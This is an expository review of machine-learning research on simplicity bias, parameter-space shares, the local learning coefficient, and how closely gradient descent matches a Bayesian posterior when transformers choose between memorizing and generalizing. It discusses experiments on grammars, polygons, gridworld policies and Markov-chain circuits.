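The shares are easy to calculate for a single unit with two inputs, each −1 or 1. The unit outputs "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, where w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero.

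| Function | Share of settings | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 10.8% | 3.2 |
| "Yes" if the first input is 1 | 10.8% | 3.2 |
| "Yes" only if both inputs are 1 | 4.4% | 4.5 |
| "Yes" if the inputs differ | 0 | No finite length |

The last function has a very short program, but this unit cannot compute it, whatever its weights. A network with a hidden layer can, so the function's share depends on the architecture.

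Valle Pérez and colleagues measured shares in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The network has 128 possible inputs, so each function corresponds to one of about 3 × 10^38 strings of 128 zeros and ones. Some functions came up repeatedly, although if all were equally likely, even 10 billion random settings would almost certainly never give the same function twice. All the frequent functions had low complexity on a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns needed to build a string. The researchers estimate that the shares span about 39 orders of magnitude.

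They explain this with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

share of f ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an approximation to the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound says that a complex function cannot have a large share, but it allows a simple function to have a small one. It also does not prove that any particular network favours simple functions, so that still requires an experiment.

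Sampling can't find the strategies of interest in a transformer. A function much longer than 33 bits will probably never appear in a sample of 10 billion parameter settings, and a memorizing predictor may be far longer than that because it may have to store thousands of numbers. Researchers would also have to decide how close real-valued predictions must be to count as matching.

The choice of tolerance can reverse the ranking. Suppose the settings within ε of one solution have a share of 0.01 × ε^(1/4), and those within ε of another have a share of ε^(1/2). The first solution has the lower LLC, but the second has the larger share at every tolerance above 10^(−8). A network with limited data may distinguish solutions only at these coarser tolerances.

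### The factor-of-five correction

Program size avoids these problems, but it can be a poor measure of how easy a strategy is for a transformer. In the classification setting of Wurgaft and colleagues, the two predictors had almost the same loss when each item was a list of 16 numbers and D was low. Memorizing therefore had little advantage in loss, but the transformers still memorized.

Within the hierarchical model, this behaviour would mean that memorizing a few items is much simpler than copying a label from the context. But the programs for the two strategies had roughly the same compressed size, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in the three conditions with 16-number items. The corrected model fitted well, although it still gave memorizing too little weight at some low values of D.

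The mismatch plausibly arises because the two methods differ more in complexity for a transformer than they do in Python. To copy a label, a transformer has to compare the new item with the items in its context and then retrieve the label of the best match. To label a few memorized items, it only needs a fixed rule from item to label. In Python, both methods take a few lines that call the same library. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest replacing program size with a measure that depends on the architecture.

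How much the correction shifts the prior depends on the exponent β. Suppose the memorizing and generalizing programs both take 4,000 bits, so the prior starts even, and the correction raises the generalizing program's count to 20,000 bits. The prior then favours memorizing by 78 bits if β = 0.5, but by only 2 bits, or 4 to 1, if β = 0.2.

The factor also changes the model's predictions at higher D because it applies to the whole map. If each stored item adds 512 bits (16 numbers of 32 bits each), the memorizing predictor counts as simpler up to about 31 items. Without the factor, it would count as more complex with even one stored item.

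### Compressibility and the LLC

Urdshals and colleagues connect description length with the learning coefficient by building an explicit code. The sender and receiver share a network architecture and agree on a finite list of distributions. Every distribution the network can produce is within a small error ε of one on the list. The sender names the listed distribution closest to the best fit, then encodes the data with it.

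The codeword for a listed distribution has length

log(total parameter volume / volume of settings within ε of the distribution).

The length of a distribution's codeword is the negative logarithm of the share of parameter settings that approximate the distribution to within ε, so a distribution that many settings approximate gets a short codeword. A smaller ε gives a finer list of distributions, which encodes the data more efficiently but needs longer codewords. With n examples, the best ε is proportional to 1/n, and naming the distribution takes about λ log n nats. The penalty in the free energy formula is therefore also the length of a message that identifies the model.

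The proof assumes that the network can reproduce the true distribution exactly. It also measures length in terms of one network's parameter space, so it does not imply that a solution with a low LLC can be written as a short Python program.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection in practice on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved throughout training. They rounded all the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98, though the linear fits leave out some of the saved copies.

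This is useful evidence that LLC estimates reflect a real property of large transformers. But both quantities increase during training, so they would correlate even if neither explained the other. The theory also concerns very small increases in loss, whereas 0.5 nats is a large increase that divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1.65. Urdshals and colleagues report similar results with other tolerances, and they warn that LLC estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings.

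Their argument for why rounding should track the LLC is informal. It predicts that the number of bits per weight is

(λ / number of weights) × log₂(1/ε),

where ε is the tolerated increase in loss. To derive this, they require only that a rounding cell (the box of settings that round to the same values) has no more volume than the low-loss region, not that it fits inside.

The difference matters when the region is long and thin. Suppose the loss is x² and a second weight has no effect, so λ = 1/2. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight. But x has to be within 0.01 of its best value, which takes 100 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, or 6.6 bits. Uniform rounding uses another 6.6 bits on the second weight, which needs none. The formula gives the right average for a code that uses its bits efficiently, but only half the number of bits per weight that uniform rounding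 uses.

### Separating complexity from parameter share

Because simple functions tend to have large shares, it is hard to tell whether simplicity or share influences training. The choice of complexity measure makes this harder. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried the size of the smallest Boolean expression for a function and two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. All correlated with the share, but they differed in which regularities they captured.

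Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, varied complexity and parameter share separately, using 27 pairs of seven-input functions. The pairs covered low, medium and high values of Lempel–Ziv complexity, parameter share and the fraction of inputs on which the two functions disagree. For each pair, a network trained alternately on the two functions. Six learning rates, six switching intervals and ten repetitions gave 9,720 runs in total.

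Skriloff measured how close each network came to performing both tasks well and how much its performance on the first task fluctuated. The amount of disagreement explained 94% of the variation in the first measure and 50% in the second. Complexity and share each explained at most 0.03% of either. Skriloff suggests that share matters little because a single training run occupies one point in parameter space at a time and responds to the local slope. In biological evolution, where share does matter, a whole population explores the space.

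This is evidence against the idea that parameter share governs every aspect of training. It is weaker evidence about the choice between strategies, because the network received the correct label for every input in both tasks. A prior should have the most influence when two functions fit the training data equally well, and neither task created that situation.

Researchers could test that choice with a small change to the design. They could select two functions with equal complexity but different shares, train networks only on inputs where the functions agree, and count how often the networks learn each one. If share matters independently of complexity, the networks should learn the function with the larger share more often.

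### Grammar length and syntactic generalization

A grammar offers another way to define complexity before looking at a network. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used grammars to study which of two verb-agreement rules transformers learn. In "my zebra by the yaks swims", the verb agrees with the subject, "zebra". A rule based only on word order might instead make the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". Both rules fit the training sentences, but the test sentences distinguished between them.

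The researchers compared four grammars. A hierarchical grammar builds sentences from nested phrases and follows the subject rule. A regular grammar builds them from left to right and follows the nearest-noun rule. A flat grammar lists every sentence type in the training data, and a one-state grammar allows any kind of word to follow any other. The prior gives less probability to grammars with more symbols and production rules.

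The table shows log probabilities in nats, where values closer to zero are better. The posterior column leaves out a constant that is the same for all four grammars.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Posterior, 120 types | Posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Flat list | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
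| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar has the highest posterior, and transformers trained on those types chose the verb form that agreed with the subject nearly 100% of the time. With only 12 types, the one-state grammar has the highest posterior, and transformers trained on them chose the agreeing form about half the time, showing no preference for either rule. The posterior matched the networks' behaviour in both cases.

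The match with 12 types depends on including the one-state grammar. A comparison of only the hierarchical and regular grammars would have predicted the subject rule there too. The one-state grammar does not use the preceding nouns, so it should get verb agreement wrong even in the kinds of sentences that appeared in training. This prediction would also be worth checking.

Ahuja and colleagues tried 49 combinations of prior settings, and the hierarchical grammar scored higher than the regular grammar on the 120 types every time. The result is much more sensitive to how many times each sentence type is counted. The posterior includes each type once, but the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 417 per type. Counting every type n times multiplies the fit column by n and leaves the prior unchanged. By this arithmetic, the regular grammar would overtake the hierarchical one at 11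 copies of each type, and the flat list would have the highest posterior from about 94 copies.

Counting types comes from research on how children acquire language, where Perfors and colleagues (2011) used it so that word frequencies would not dominate their comparison of sentence structures. But the transformers' loss was calculated on sentences, so a literal Bayesian calculation over the training data would favour memorizing the list. The explanation therefore needs a rule for how much evidence a network takes from repeated examples, just as the hierarchical Bayesian model needs one for training steps. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation and do not conclude that the transformers contain these grammars.

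### Is the explanation circular?

If we see which strategy a network adopts first and then choose a measure that makes that strategy simpler, its simplicity doesn't explain why the network adopted it first. With six measures, and choices to make within each, we could probably find one to fit either order. The factor-of-five correction is open to this objection because Wurgaft and colleagues introduced it after seeing that the transformers memorized.

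One safeguard is to choose the complexity measure before looking at the behaviour. The grammar prior meets this condition fairly well, since it comes from earlier work on a different kind of learner. Marty and colleagues met it by measuring each feature on separate networks. But researchers can still have other choices to make after fixing the measure, as the counting of sentence types shows.

Wurgaft and colleagues held out data, which guards against constants that work only for the fitted points. This would not expose a poorly justified correction, because the factor of five applied to the held-out points as well. A stronger test would keep the factor at five and predict the behaviour of networks trained on items of a new size, such as 32 numbers.

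The most convincing safeguard is to change the bias towards simple functions and see whether the outcome changes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, using ten-layer networks with the same seven yes-or-no inputs. The networks used the tanh activation function, which maps every value to between −1 and 1. In such networks, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias.

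One experiment compared networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 with networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 8, which have a weaker bias toward simple functions. The networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then predicted the outputs for the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors in these predictions. The function they learned most often was usually more complex than the correct one, whereas the networks with the stronger bias usually learned a simpler one.

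Even with the weaker bias, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions remained about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total at each level grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50.

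Wider initial weights also change where training starts and how the network responds to each step, so widening them may affect more than the bias. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex functions. A simplicity bias predicts this, but the result can't rule out that wide initial weights harm performance in general, because performance on those functions was already poor. Networks of rectified linear units are a useful control because their bias barely changes with the width of the initial distribution, so their errors on simple functions should not change much either.

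In a second experiment, Mingard and colleagues restricted complexity by discarding any learned function above a chosen limit. When the limit was below the complexity of the correct function, the networks usually could not fit the training data. Raising the limit further made little difference to the strongly biased networks, because they rarely learned the complex functions it allowed, but it steadily increased the error of a learner that chose at random among all functions fitting the data.

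The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pattern on photographs and handwritten digits. Networks with wider initial weights made more errors, and the difference between the networks shrank as the researchers replaced more of the training labels with wrong ones. For images, the researchers used a different complexity measure, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed. Changing the measure for a new data set could raise the objection again, but Valle Pérez and colleagues had already used this one on images in 2018.

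In their main experiments, Mingard and colleagues recorded each function when the network first fitted all its training labels. Their results therefore concern which solution a network finds first, not when it replaces one solution with another. Applying the same approach to mixtures of tasks would test the trade-off directly. If the trade-off holds, then at intermediate D, weakening a transformer's bias towards simplicity should shorten the period in which it follows ridge regression.

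## Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian posterior?

Changing a network's bias towards simple functions changes which function it learns first. Under the trade-off accounts, later switches between solutions also follow the pattern of a Bayesian posterior. This is a larger claim, and it needs separate evidence because gradient descent does not calculate a posterior.

### Dataset size, examples seen and training steps

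In the crossover formula, n is the number of independent examples the posterior is conditioned on. Experiments on strategy switching increase one of three other quantities instead of n.

| Quantity increased | Experiment | Does an exact posterior change? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set, with new networks for each size | Switching from colour to shape in images of digits | Yes |
| Number of new examples seen during one run | Switching from ridge regression to memorized tasks | Yes |
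| Number of steps on a fixed training set | Grokking on arithmetic tables | No |

The formula applies most directly to networks trained on training sets of different sizes. The evidence also grows in a run that supplies new sequences at every step, but gradient descent uses each batch only once, and the network may learn little from it. More steps on a fixed training set leave the posterior unchanged, so a switch in strategy during such a run can't come from a change in the posterior.

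Chen and colleagues calculated the posterior of their small compression network for different numbers of examples, n, but trained the network on fixed sets of 1,000 examples. A run of 4,500 passes in batches of 20 took 225,000 steps, while n stayed at 1,000. Comparing the two therefore relies on an analogy between early training and inference from fewer examples. For reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues propose counting every episode the network has seen, so S steps of B episodes each give n = B × S. They acknowledge that the exact relation between the posterior and the solutions that training reaches is unknown.

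### Regions and paths

A posterior assigns a probability to every region of parameter space, whereas gradient descent keeps a single setting of the parameters and updates it according to the local slope of the loss.

The earlier one-parameter loss had a broad minimum at w = 0 and a narrow, lower one at w = 2, and its posterior switched from the broad minimum to the narrow one at n = 381. Gradient descent with small steps on the same loss ends at the broad minimum if it starts below w = 1.71 and at the narrow one if it starts above. If the starting points are spread evenly between −3 and 3, about 78% of runs end at the broad minimum, whether n is 10 or 10 million.

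Gradient descent can also slow down near a solution and then leave it. For example, if the loss near a solution is x² − y², gradient descent moves x towards zero and y away from zero. A path that starts with a tiny y therefore approaches the solution and stays near it for a while before leaving. Reducing the starting value of y from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the time until y reaches 1. The training curve would show a plateau, but a posterior based on many examples would put almost no probability near this solution because nearby points have lower loss.

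Carroll and colleagues think the ridge solution somehow influences training through the shape of the loss. They call the unknown principle "dynamic internal model selection" and expect the loss and the local learning coefficient (LLC) to be the main factors in it.

### Polygons in training

The network of Chen and colleagues is small enough that training can be compared with the posterior one solution at a time. Its solutions include the pentagon, the hexagon and squares. There are also variants in which the network outputs a constant 1/12, the average value of an input, for an input that no corner represents.

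| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Square, constant for one missing input | 0.10417 | about 5 (estimated) |
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon, constant for the missing input | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

Chen and colleagues started one set of runs close to a square, so that training would be more likely to pass through high-loss solutions. About a quarter of these 30 runs changed from one solution to another. They started another 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. In both sets, the loss stayed level near the values of known polygons and dropped suddenly between them. The estimated LLC rose in steps as the loss dropped.

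Training and the posterior therefore involve the same solutions but switch between them differently. Some training runs went from the square with a constant to the pentagon, and some from the pentagon to the pentagon with a constant. None went from the pentagon to the hexagon, which is the clearest switch in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that this switch may be possible in training but very unlikely at any given step.

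With the published values and the actual training set size of 1,000 examples, the free energy formula favours the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1, yet training did not move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Training did move from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a constant, although the formula favours the plain pentagon by about 30 to 1 and the order reverses only at about 1,600 examples. Chance differences between training sets of this size would rarely reverse the 30-to-1 preference. Gradient descent can therefore move to a solution with lower loss even when the complexity penalty keeps the posterior on the simpler one.

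### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that every transition in training has a matching transition in the posterior, which they call its Bayesian antecedent. If training moves from solution A to solution B, there should be some number of examples at which B overtakes A in posterior probability. A transition in the posterior need not have a match in training, since a high barrier between the two solutions can keep training from moving to B.

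The hypothesis doesn't require B to be more probable than A at the size of the training set, so the move to the pentagon with a constant doesn't contradict it. It also doesn't require B to be the most probable solution overall at any n. According to the formula, the pentagon with a constant never is, because at every n either the plain pentagon or the hexagon is more probable.

A training transition that lowered the loss, the LLC and the constant term of the free energy together would clearly refute the hypothesis. The later solution would then have the lower free energy at every n, so the posterior would never switch to it from the earlier one as n grew. If the constants were equal, a fall in both loss and LLC would be enough. In practice the constants are poorly known, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Chen and colleagues approximated them using only the prior density at each solution.

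Eight kinds of transition appeared in training. The analysis supports a Bayesian antecedent for six of them. It is inconclusive for the other two, because the posterior would switch at such a small sample size n that slight errors in the LLC or the constants determine the result. The estimator also gave negative LLCs for some of the flattest squares, which is impossible for a true LLC, but the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

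The order of the transitions provides a stricter test. Suppose training goes from A to B to C, and the posterior makes the same moves as n increases. Ignoring constant terms, the second move must then lower the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the first. If it lowered the loss by more, C would overtake B in the posterior before B overtook A. The polygons pass this test. Moving from the square with a constant to the pentagon lowers the loss by 0.018 per unit of added LLC, and adding a constant to the pentagon lowers it by 0.005.

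Grokking is a harder case for the hypothesis. The estimated LLC falls while the training loss hardly changes, so any antecedent would have to depend on the lower-order terms.

### Policies in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues tested the same idea in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Their posterior weights each parameter setting in proportion to exp(−n × regret) times its prior density. The network had to steer a mouse to cheese on an 11 × 11 grid, a task with only 14,520 possible starting positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly. The network had 15 convolutional layers and was much larger than the task required.

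Across 25 runs with the same settings but different random starts, the LLC averaged 28 for the first policy (random moves up or left), 126 for the second (heading for the top-left corner) and 329 for the third (going straight to the cheese). The standard deviations were 6, 47 and 85. The rise is large compared with the variation between runs and is in the direction the hypothesis requires.

Some runs skipped the middle policy. The reward shrinks by a fixed factor for each extra step the mouse takes. When this factor was 0.99 and the cheese appeared at a random position in 60% or 70% of episodes, the networks went directly from the first policy to the last.

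An accuracy-complexity trade-off could explain why some runs skip the middle policy. That policy is the most probable at some n, according to the leading terms of the formula, only if the first improvement in regret is large enough relative to the second. The average LLC rises by 98 in the first transition and by 203 in the second, so the first improvement would have to be at least 48% as large as the second. If the LLCs stay roughly the same when the settings change, researchers could use the exact regrets to check whether this rule predicts which runs skip the middle policy. That would be a more demanding test than checking whether the LLC rises.

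The LLC also fell gradually during the final stage in every run, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a move towards simpler ways of representing the same policy. A posterior would favour these simpler representations as soon as it concentrated on the policy, but training took many steps to reach them.

### Stages with falling complexity

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide transformer training into stages, with a boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve levelled off. One of their networks, a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, first learned which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow another, then learned common longer sequences. Later it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Most stages matched a change of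 this kind, and runs with other random starts gave similar stages.

In their regression transformer, the late fall in the LLC came while the network was specializing to the kind of data it was trained on. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the theory, in which a network becomes more complex as its loss falls.

Hoogland and colleagues note that lower-order terms can also affect which solution the posterior favours. The fall in the LLC may also resemble the one in the gridworld, with the network finding a simpler way to make nearly the same predictions, in which case there would be no change of solution for the antecedent hypothesis to explain. This cannot be settled from the LLC curve alone, partly because the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in mid-training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by keeping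 the sampler close to the current parameters.

### Which functions does training find?

Another way to compare training with a posterior is to count the final functions and ignore the path training took to reach them. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it a million times from random starting points on 10,000 images, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 different functions.

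For the Bayesian comparison, the researchers drew a million samples from a Gaussian process that approximates the posterior of a very wide network. The training runs and the Bayesian samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the runs and 99.96% of the samples. Each function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The researchers found similar correlations for clothing images, film reviews and a small radar dataset, and for several variants of gradient descent.

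The agreement between training and the posterior is less surprising than the number of possible functions makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each test image. If training and the posterior give similar error rates on each of a few difficult images, they will also give similar probabilities for a great many functions.

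The experiment also does not test whether training weighs complexity against fit, because every function it compares fits the training labels perfectly. Under the likelihood that Mingard and colleagues define, the posterior odds between two such functions equal their prior odds. The results therefore suggest only that training follows the prior closely.

Some evidence also suggests that gradient descent differs from a Bayesian posterior. Mingard and colleagues sampled from the neural tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. The functions they sampled accounted for only 65.8% of the results of ordinary training. They also cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who sampled finite-width networks and found larger differences between Bayesian and trained networks. The Gaussian process is a limited stand-in for finite-width networks because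 its features do not adapt to the data.

Mingard and colleagues claim only that training behaves like a Bayesian sampler to a first approximation, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as the learning rate.

### What the learning rate changes

The learning rate is not part of the posterior, but under some conditions it determines how closely training resembles sampling from one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how, at a constant learning rate, the parameters first move towards a minimum and then bounce around it. With suitable settings, the values they take while bouncing approximate samples from a posterior.

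*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition for a closer match: the random error in the slope must have the same size in every direction and must not change during training. Training would then visit parameter settings with probability proportional to

exp(−cost / T),

where the cost is the total loss on the training set plus any penalty on the parameters, and the temperature T is proportional to the amount of noise. The result is an exact posterior if T = 1.

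With a flat prior, raising the temperature to T has the same effect as dividing the number of examples, n, by T. In the one-parameter example, the broad minimum would have 92% of the probability with 1,000 examples at T = 10, the same as with 100 examples at T = 1. With 1,000 examples at T = 1, its share would fall to 0.3%. More steps at the same temperature would not change these shares once training had reached its long-run distribution, but it might never reach it. At T = 10, a point at the top of the barrier is about e^850 times less probable than one at the broad minimum, so a run that started on one side would practically never cross.

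A constant learning rate limits how much data gradient descent can use, even without a barrier. For example, gradient descent can estimate the average of a stream of numbers by moving its estimate a fraction η of the way towards each new number. If η is always 0.01, a number seen 100 steps ago counts only 37% as much as the newest one, and the estimate never becomes more precise than an ordinary average of 199 numbers, however long the stream. If η is 1/t at step t, the estimate is exactly the average of all t numbers, and its precision keeps improving. If η falls as 1/√t, the estimate is about as precise as an ordinary average of 2√t numbers.

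A similar limit may explain why some of the transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate levelled off before they fully agreed with the memorizing predictor, as is clear at D = 256. When the researchers repeated urn and regression experiments with a learning rate that decayed as the inverse square root of the step number, the networks could follow the predicted curves more closely. Too few training steps are therefore unlikely to have caused the early plateau, because a lower learning rate moves the parameters less at each step.

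They compare this result, very loosely, with a theorem by Geman and Geman, who showed that cooling a sampler slowly makes it more likely to reach the most probable state. In the transformer experiments, that state is the memorizing solution whenever that solution has the lower loss. Networks that followed the Bayesian curve more closely therefore did worse on new tasks, because they memorized sooner.

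The effect was fragile, as longer training could bring the plateau back even under conditions where the falling learning rate had removed it over fewer steps. In one regression setting, the effect appeared when the learning rate took 500 steps to rise to its maximum before falling, but not when this warm-up took 5,000 steps. A longer warm-up changes neither the tasks nor the complexity of the predictors, so the hierarchical model can represent the difference only by fitting new constants.

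The length of the warm-up may have had an indirect effect through the later learning rate. In a common version of this schedule, the later decay depends on the warm-up length, so a warm-up ten times as long makes the learning rate about 3.2 times as high at every later step. If Wurgaft and colleagues used that version, the higher temperature could explain the failure. Otherwise, the first few thousand steps had a lasting effect on the network, which would be harder to reconcile with a posterior. Repeating the experiment with the same learning rates after step 5,000 would distinguish the two explanations.

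### How close is the resemblance?

The evidence supports using the posterior as a rough guide to which functions an image classifier will learn and to how solutions usually change during training, from simple ones with higher loss to complex ones with lower loss, but not to calculate when a particular network will switch. The same data can lead to different results depending on the starting point and the learning rate.

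Researchers could directly test whether gradient descent matches the posterior in the network of Chen and colleagues. They could train many copies on sets of 100 to 2,000 examples, starting from widely spread parameters, and compare each polygon's frequency with its posterior probability. If hexagons remained rare above 700 examples at every learning rate, the posterior would be a poor predictor of the final solution, even in a network where the free energy formula works well.

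## Why do some simple solutions never give way?

According to the trade-off account, the memorizing predictor should eventually replace ridge regression at every finite D, because it always has the lower training loss. Yet the networks that Carroll and colleagues trained on 362 or more regression tasks still followed ridge regression after 150,000 steps. Raventós and colleagues found that, above the task diversity threshold, extra data moved their networks even closer to ridge regression.

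Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations but reach no firm conclusion. The network may have trained too little, it may have too little capacity, it may have lost the ability to change, or gradient descent may actually differ from Bayesian selection.

### Would more training be enough?

Lack of training time does not seem to explain why some networks kept the simple solution. If it did, the trade-off account would survive unchanged. In the regression runs, the loss on new tasks reached its lowest point later as the number of tasks (D) increased, at step 14,700 for 128 tasks and step 29,700 for 256. But with 362 to 724 tasks, the lowest point came between steps 28,300 and 39,900, and the loss then stayed low for more than 100,000 steps. The training loss had also levelled off in every network except those with 182 and 256 tasks. Data were not scarce either, since the network with 362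 tasks saw about 424,000 sequences from each task.

Raventós and colleagues recorded the training step at which their smaller model came closest to ridge regression. Up to 1,024 tasks, this step grew roughly as D^0.47, where D is the number of tasks, so doubling D delayed it by about 39%. With more tasks, this pattern broke, and the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended after 2 million steps. This counts against the idea that adding tasks only delays the switch slightly. However, the learning rate rose during the first half of each run and fell during the second, so a longer run stretched the whole schedule. We therefore can't infer from this result what would happen if training continued at a steady learning rate.

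A loss of plasticity would mean that late training steps change the network less than early ones. Carroll and colleagues note that the threshold roughly coincides with a general fall in the local learning coefficient. The collapse of internal weights that can accompany such a fall could make further changes difficult. Researchers could test this by training a network for a long time on unlimited tasks, then continuing its training on only 64 tasks. If it memorized them about as fast as a new network, lost plasticity would be an unlikely explanation.

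Gradient descent may also not follow the posterior, and weight decay is one possible reason. In Bayesian inference, the prior's contribution stays fixed while the evidence grows with every example. Ordinary weight decay keeps the same strength relative to the average loss, so its total penalty grows in proportion to the number of examples. If the memorizing solution needs larger weights and its advantage in average loss is too small to offset the added penalty, the simpler solution remains favored however long training continues.

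This would produce a permanent threshold at a finite D. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold considerably. But Carroll and colleagues trained without weight decay and still saw networks stay with ridge regression, so weight decay is not necessary for the effect.

### Does relative distance rule out a hard threshold?

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that networks above the threshold only move towards ridge regression, the generalizing predictor. In their regression runs with D = 256 and D = 512, the network moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor over 100,000 steps, but it approached the memorizing predictor faster. The relative distance, which is 0 at the generalizing predictor and 1 at the memorizing one, therefore kept rising. They argue that Raventós and colleagues missed this by looking only at the absolute distance to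 ridge regression.

The absolute distance can mislead. For example, suppose the squared distance between the two predictors is 1, and the network's output is a mixture of them plus an unrelated error.

| | Weight on memorizing | Unrelated squared error | Distance to generalizing predictor | Distance to memorizing predictor | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.31 | 0.1 |
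| Later | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.3 |

The network gets closer to the generalizing predictor only because its unrelated error shrinks. This error does not affect the relative distance, so that is the better measure of which way the network is moving between the two predictors.

A rising curve is weak evidence about where the network will end up. A curve that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 may level off before it reaches 0.5, and some of the runs by Wurgaft and colleagues did level off early. Extrapolating from the rising curves, they think the switch would probably come at every value of D they examined, although it might take very long training.

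The meaning of a given relative distance also changes with D, because the formula divides by the distance between the predictors. If a network's predictions deviate from ridge regression by 0.01 in the direction of the memorizing predictor, the relative distance is 0.1 when the predictors are 0.1 apart, but 0.5 when they are 0.02 apart. At high D, where the predictors are closer together, a change too small to matter for the loss can therefore look as if the network has moved halfway from ridge regression to memorization.

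A network can also move towards the memorizing predictor without storing tasks. Before the first example in a context, ridge regression predicts zero, while the memorizing predictor uses the average of the D stored weight lists. A network that learned only this average, which is eight numbers in these experiments, would have a higher relative distance without memorizing any single task.

The values of D matter too. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold for their base model above 16,000 tasks, and below it they also saw extra data move the network towards memorizing. A rise at 256 or 512 tasks does not directly contradict this, because the networks differed and the data of Wurgaft and colleagues were eight times less noisy, so the threshold may have been different. But it does not show that networks far above their threshold will eventually switch.

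### Four circuits for predicting Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues examined the network's internals to find what limits each strategy. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from D Markov chains with ten states each. The main runs used 8 to 1,024 chains, sequences of 256 states and a million training steps. Each layer had an attention block, which combines information from different positions, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately.

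These networks can generalize or memorize, and can do either with single states or pairs of neighbouring states. To find the circuit behind each of these four behaviours, the researchers replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average over many sequences, then measured how much the predictions changed.

| Behaviour | What the circuit does |
|---|---|
| Generalizing from single states | Averages over the context to get the frequency of each state, and ignores the current state |
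| Memorizing with single states | Uses those frequencies to recognize the chain, then combines its stored transition probabilities with the current state |
| Generalizing from pairs | Finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them |
| Memorizing with pairs | Encodes each neighbouring pair, averages the codes to recognize the chain, then looks up its transition probabilities |

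The circuit that generalizes from pairs is an induction head. Its first attention block labels each state with the state before it, and its second searches these labels for the current state. This procedure does not depend on the number of chains.

The circuit for memorizing with pairs needs its feedforward blocks. The sequences ABABAB and AAABBB contain the same number of each state. Their neighbouring pairs also have the same counts of first members and of second members. If the network encoded the two members separately and averaged the codes, both sequences would produce the same average. The first feedforward block therefore gives each pair its own code. The average of these codes, called a task vector, identifies the chain, and the second feedforward block turns it into a prediction.

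To check this, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain. They also found that the vectors in memorizing networks encoded which chain was likely, rather than directly recording the pair frequencies.

### A lower boundary set by learning speed

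Gibson and colleagues attribute the boundary at about 94 chains to which competing circuit forms first. Above that boundary, the induction head forms before the network memorizes.

Suppose the output is a weighted mixture of two circuits' predictions. Training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently gives the correct next state a higher probability. A circuit with a larger weight also receives a larger training signal, so an early lead tends to grow. The circuit that starts working first can therefore come to dominate the output, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

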